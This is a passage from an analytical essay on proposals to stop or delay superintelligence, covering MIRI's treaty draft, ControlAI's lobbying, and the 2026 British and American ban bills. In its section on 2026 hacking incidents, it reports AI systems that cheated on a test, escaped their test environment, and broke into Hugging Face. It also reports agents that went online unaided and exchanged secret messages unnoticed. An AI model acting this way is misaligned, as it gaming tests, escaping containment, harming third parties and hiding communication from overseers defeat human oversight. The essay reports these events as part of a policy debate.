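The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, tried to close this gap a year later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so people could keep using it but could not train another like it.

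The coalition would track new chips from the factory and find the existing ones through purchase records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement explains why hardware is the easier target: Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. By the reckoning in *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a related draft on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 16 such chips need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. (It assumes faster, less precise arithmetic than the example above.)

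Unlike Miotti's plan, the agreement also bans research into better general AI methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate the million in the example becomes about 3.5 billion. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone equalled about two years of ordinary improvement. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but argue that abilities would keep growing through better methods if only hardware were limited.

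A Narrow Path argues that its research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. It is harder to see how they would catch a small group testing new ideas below 10²² FLOP, where the agreement requires no monitoring. The ban is the hardest part of the draft to enforce, and over 20 years it is probably also the most necessary.

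Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but that new methods could undermine it. They cite o1 and its successors as an early sign. Their 10²⁴ limit is a guess. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the known relationships between compute and performance assume fixed methods and data, both of which were improving quickly. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for an agreement "does not exist today", and suggest starting with transparency measures and phasing in the restrictions.

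### Rival states, concentrated power and lost benefits

A country that stops alone achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. Their agreement therefore has to cover everyone, but the United States and China, which must enforce it, also have the most to gain from cheating.

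China is a difficult case for *A Narrow Path* in particular, because the plan relies on politically independent regulators. One critic pointed out that Chinese regulators are rarely independent and that local governments protect local industry. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. The critic also expected China to have less reason to comply once it could make advanced chips itself. These are reasons to rely more on inspections, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out at Chinese civil nuclear sites, than on regulators' independence.

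A newer proposal assumes that America and China will both try to cheat. The AI Futures Project, an American research non-profit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scheme in which the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side could audit. China might accept because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. America is ahead, so it has less reason to sign unless its government comes to believe that winning would be fatal.

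Detection alone would not stop a violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could break the agreement openly and move quickly, because the chips would still exist. The 16,000-chip cluster would pass their limit in under two days, though superintelligence would presumably take much longer. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend the delay to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues judged that too costly. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and leave stronger measures open. Stronger measures against America or China could lead to nuclear war, which is Miotti's reason for trying cooperation first.

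Others worry about the power that such a system would give to governments. Miotti replies that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their back garden either, and that letting dangerous AI spread would eventually require far more surveillance than controlling a few data centres now. The comparison works better for data centres than for research, since interviewing scientists about their ideas is more intrusive than counting machines. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but answer that the race could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. Those people could use it to rule the world only if they could control it, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely, so their argument is most persuasive to readers who are more optimistic about alignment than they are.

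Delaying more advanced AI means going without the benefits it would have provided in the meantime. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. It suggests "pacing" as an alternative, which would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encourage any company that crosses one to move staff and chips to other work, such as putting existing AI to use. Miotti expects society to automate most labour even without superintelligence, and MIRI's agreement exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But a patient whose cure needed a more capable general model would still have to wait, and the case for making that patient wait depends on how likely extinction is.

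### What a ban on AI improving AI would forbid

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2024, Miotti said that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their own models to speed up the work of engineers building the next ones. Miotti called this a matter of degree and said the danger grows as companies hand more of the work to systems they don't understand. A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that some large technology companies claimed AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code.

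Some of that code has nothing to do with training models, so the ban would not cover it. The ban could cover code that a language model writes for its own successor, because both models are found systems. When the podcast's host asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses a model this way, Miotti didn't say outright that the law would forbid it, but he wanted companies to have protocols against runaway self-improvement and to teach their staff how dangerous it is.

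Much would depend on what counts as considerable help. An AI might write most of a laboratory's code while people still choose the experiments and wait for chips to run them, so that progress is hardly any faster. A workable law would have to specify whether it measures the share of the work that AI does or how much AI speeds up progress. The laboratory would be in breach if the law measured share, but could dispute the matter for years if it measured speed. IFP's suggested pacing would require the same choice, since it leaves the thresholds to later analysis.

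The ban would also stop companies from using AI to work out how to make later models safe, which is a large part of Anthropic's safety strategy. Scher and colleagues consider that strategy a gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trying to. They designed their own agreement to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, and warned that after that point governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. The median forecasts they cited in 2025 for this automation ranged from 2028 to 2033, which leaves little time to negotiate a treaty.

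## From proposal to campaigns and bills, 2025 to 2026

ControlAI tried to create the missing political will by meeting legislators one at a time and telling them that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In a progress report, its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), argued that countries will make the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence only if their leaders understand the danger, and that almost nobody was explaining it to them when the campaign began. In Miotti's view, if enough governments came to fear superintelligence as much as nuclear war, they could ban it at home, agree on a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and put pressure on countries that stayed out.

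ControlAI began its campaign in Britain in December 2024, with about three people working on Parliament and, by its own account, no contacts there. They wrote to politicians without introductions, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked each one to sign a public statement, and later to speak in debates or propose changes to the law. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices.

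This brought superintelligence some attention in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5 about AI that "may evade human oversight" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, a website that reproduces parliamentary records). Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what the government was doing towards an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd of Effra spoke of advanced AI's potential benefits for science, public services and growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Debates of this kind end without a vote, so they did not commit anyone to action.

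### How much support the signatures show

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed the British statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. These figures come from an EA Forum assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who count more than 160 meetings and report that about half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. Even if every meeting was with a different undecided politician, that rate would account for only about 78 signatures. The rest presumably came from politicians who signed by email or needed no persuading.

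lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size and political setting. Two of the eight recruited councillors or voters. The table gives their figures for the others, with a yearly average for each.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Average per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 |
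| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| People's Pledge (for an EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK (against poverty) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |

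ControlAI did well for its size, although Zero Hour may have recruited as many people per member of staff. ControlAI compares less well on MPs alone. It had about 46 after 16 months, or 35 a year, while the People's Pledge signed up 87 in one year. The assessment also says that ControlAI reached 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses, so the calculation seems to count the 32 devolved signatories but leave the other members of the devolved legislatures out of the total. The 93 Westminster signatories alone would be 6.6 per cent of that total.

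The assessment replies that ControlAI had a harder job, because the People's Pledge could draw on a sympathetic press and a Eurosceptic public, while few politicians had heard of superintelligence. The defence is reasonable, but the assessment is not independent. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclose this, and say that ControlAI commented on a draft. They also conclude that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, but a count of signatures is far too little evidence for that.

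They also rate signing as a "high" commitment, which seems generous. The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* mentions the risk of extinction and says that superintelligence would compromise national security. But its only request is that the government keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a Labour MP could sign without asking for anything the government had not already promised. The 125 signatures therefore show support for regulation, but not necessarily for a ban.

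ControlAI asked for more in Canada, where its *Campaign Statement* says the country should negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". The statement names thirteen supporters, including Liberal and Conservative MPs and several senators. One of the thirteen signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. One ControlAI staff member met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months. The work also led to parliamentary hearings, where both Miotti and Leahy, who is now ControlAI's US director, testified.

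In Britain, backbenchers' signatures are of limited use without the government's support, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. lgonza and the co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. They warn that the comparison is not like-for-like because ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers. Still, the difference suggests why the many signatures had little effect on policy.

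### The hacking incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had hacked another company without being told to. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, called the incident an "early warning shot" in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. By his account, the systems were looking for ways to cheat on a test. They escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, to steal the information they needed.

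Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had the AI Kill Switch Act ready. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An article on Lieu's office website lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters. Miotti and Wasil had called for a kill switch in 2023, together with a compute cap, which this bill lacks.

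In September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged cases in which their AI hacked other companies. The office added that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

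The Compendium predicts that people will explain such warnings away, but many did not do so after the Hugging Face attack. The attack began in a test, like o1's disputed behaviour, but it had a real victim, and the company responsible called it unprecedented. Republican and Democratic politicians responded at once.

The Compendium's other claim, that a warning shot would not make countries coordinate, has held up better. President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in the week of 21 September was an obvious opportunity for an agreement. That week, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The evidence is early, since a few months is a short time in diplomacy, but the incidents did more to advance shutdown powers, which a country can adopt alone,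 than a treaty.

### The British bill

In March 2026, before the hack, Sobel drafted a cybersecurity bill amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI advised him on it, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. The Commons does not seem to have adopted it, since Sobel was later urging the Lords to take it up.

Sobel proposed the ban on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) shows that he used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI wrote the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below are from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft written before the bill was introduced.

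The draft defines superintelligence by the damage it could do, rather than by how it compares with human intelligence. The definition covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security by neutralising, displacing, circumventing or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft would allow an AI that surpassed every human mathematician but could do nothing else, while prohibiting a much narrower system that could disable the country's defences.

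The draft bill would make building a superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, punishable by up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. The draft also covers AI that can use any of four "precursor skills" without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. It includes these because waiting until a superintelligence exists to prosecute its makers would be unsafe. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A firm that trained an AI to break into networks by itself, in order to find their weaknesses, might therefore commit the bill's most serious offence.

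The draft keeps *A Narrow Path*'s ban on AI improving AI, but with a more precise test. It would criminalize pursuing AI that does a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it influences the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. The test includes AI chip design, which Miotti was willing to exempt in 2024.

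Under this test, a laboratory could let AI write all its code and plan its experiments as long as a person approved each stage in advance, because the test doesn't measure AI's share of the work or how much it speeds up progress. For the precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" doesn't count under the draft. The research offence has no such wording, so a company might stay within the law even if an engineer approved every plan without reading it.

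The draft also has no compute cap, the central measure of the 2023 proposals. The Home Secretary would designate major suppliers of computing power, who would have to record who uses it and, where they know, for what purpose. Inspectors could enter premises and test AI systems, and a minister could stop dangerous work for up to six months at a time. All this would let the government see large training runs and intervene, but no run would be illegal merely because of its size. That avoids the problem of a threshold that wears out as methods improve. It also leaves far more to the judgement of officials, who would have to decide what counts as a material improvement. (One penalty clause contains a slip. It punishes offences under a subsection that only tells the minister to review an assessment, when it should refer to the one about developers who ignore the required precautions.)

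The draft's international duty matters a great deal because most of the leading AI companies are American and the draft would not punish work done wholly abroad. The government would have to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year, and report annually to Parliament. Other countries could still refuse to agree to the ban.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill in a letter dated 11 September. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Because they explicitly asked for a ban, their letter is better evidence of support for one than the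 125 signatures.

On the day of Sobel's speech, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers had already rejected a ban, which they did not consider the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Without their support, the bill had little chance. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that private members' bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time as well as government backing. Bills that MPs introduce after winning a ballot have priority for debate, and Parallel Parliament notes that often only these get the opportunity to progress.

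On 26 October, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but the bill was twelfth on the agenda (UK Parliament, 2026). A bill that far down usually advances only if nobody objects, and this one has not become law.

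### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

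Sanders described the target as a mind "smarter than any human", but the definition in the official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is much broader. It covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition describes AGI at least as well as superintelligence, and it could make a harmless system illegal if it was versatile enough. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra does qualify, the bill would ban a product already on sale.

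The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Sanders and Casar could reply that this is why they want a pause now, but they would then be defending restrictions on existing AI, which need a different justification from a ban on something nobody has built.

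ControlAI has no documented link to this bill, although the two bills appeared within a week of each other and share the idea of precursors. Pinsent Masons report that ControlAI was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but neither the announcement nor the official summary of this bill mentions ControlAI. It briefed congressional offices, but this does not show that it helped to write the bill. ControlAI does have a documented link to the Kill Switch Act.

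Some employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill had no number when it was unveiled, and if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

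Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' fears, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, some of them in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would make a treaty American policy, but the pause would not depend on one. The objection is serious because Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to catch up quickly.

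Daniel Castro, the president of the think tank ITIF (2026), called the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Someone who thought extinction likely could agree that the ban would sacrifice these benefits and still want it. Trump's position conflicts with the extinction premise itself. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September, adding that America was well ahead of China. He assumed, without giving a reason, that the winner could control superintelligence, which Leahy denies.

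### What the two governments chose instead

The federal government had already chosen a looser approach in a June 2026 executive order. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

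A government hostile to AI regulation took two leading models off the market without any new law, which weakens The Compendium's complaint that nobody outside the companies can stop them. But companies cannot plan around rules they have not seen, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Checking a finished model before release also does not stop anyone from training it, a gap Conjecture pointed out in 2023.

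Burnham took up one of the letter's two requests. On 30 November he announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the proposal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

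Taken literally, the Compact's main principle would forbid superintelligence until someone knows how to control it, which is most of what Sobel wants. The measures Burnham listed are milder: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. A company could probably comply with all of them and keep working towards superintelligence.
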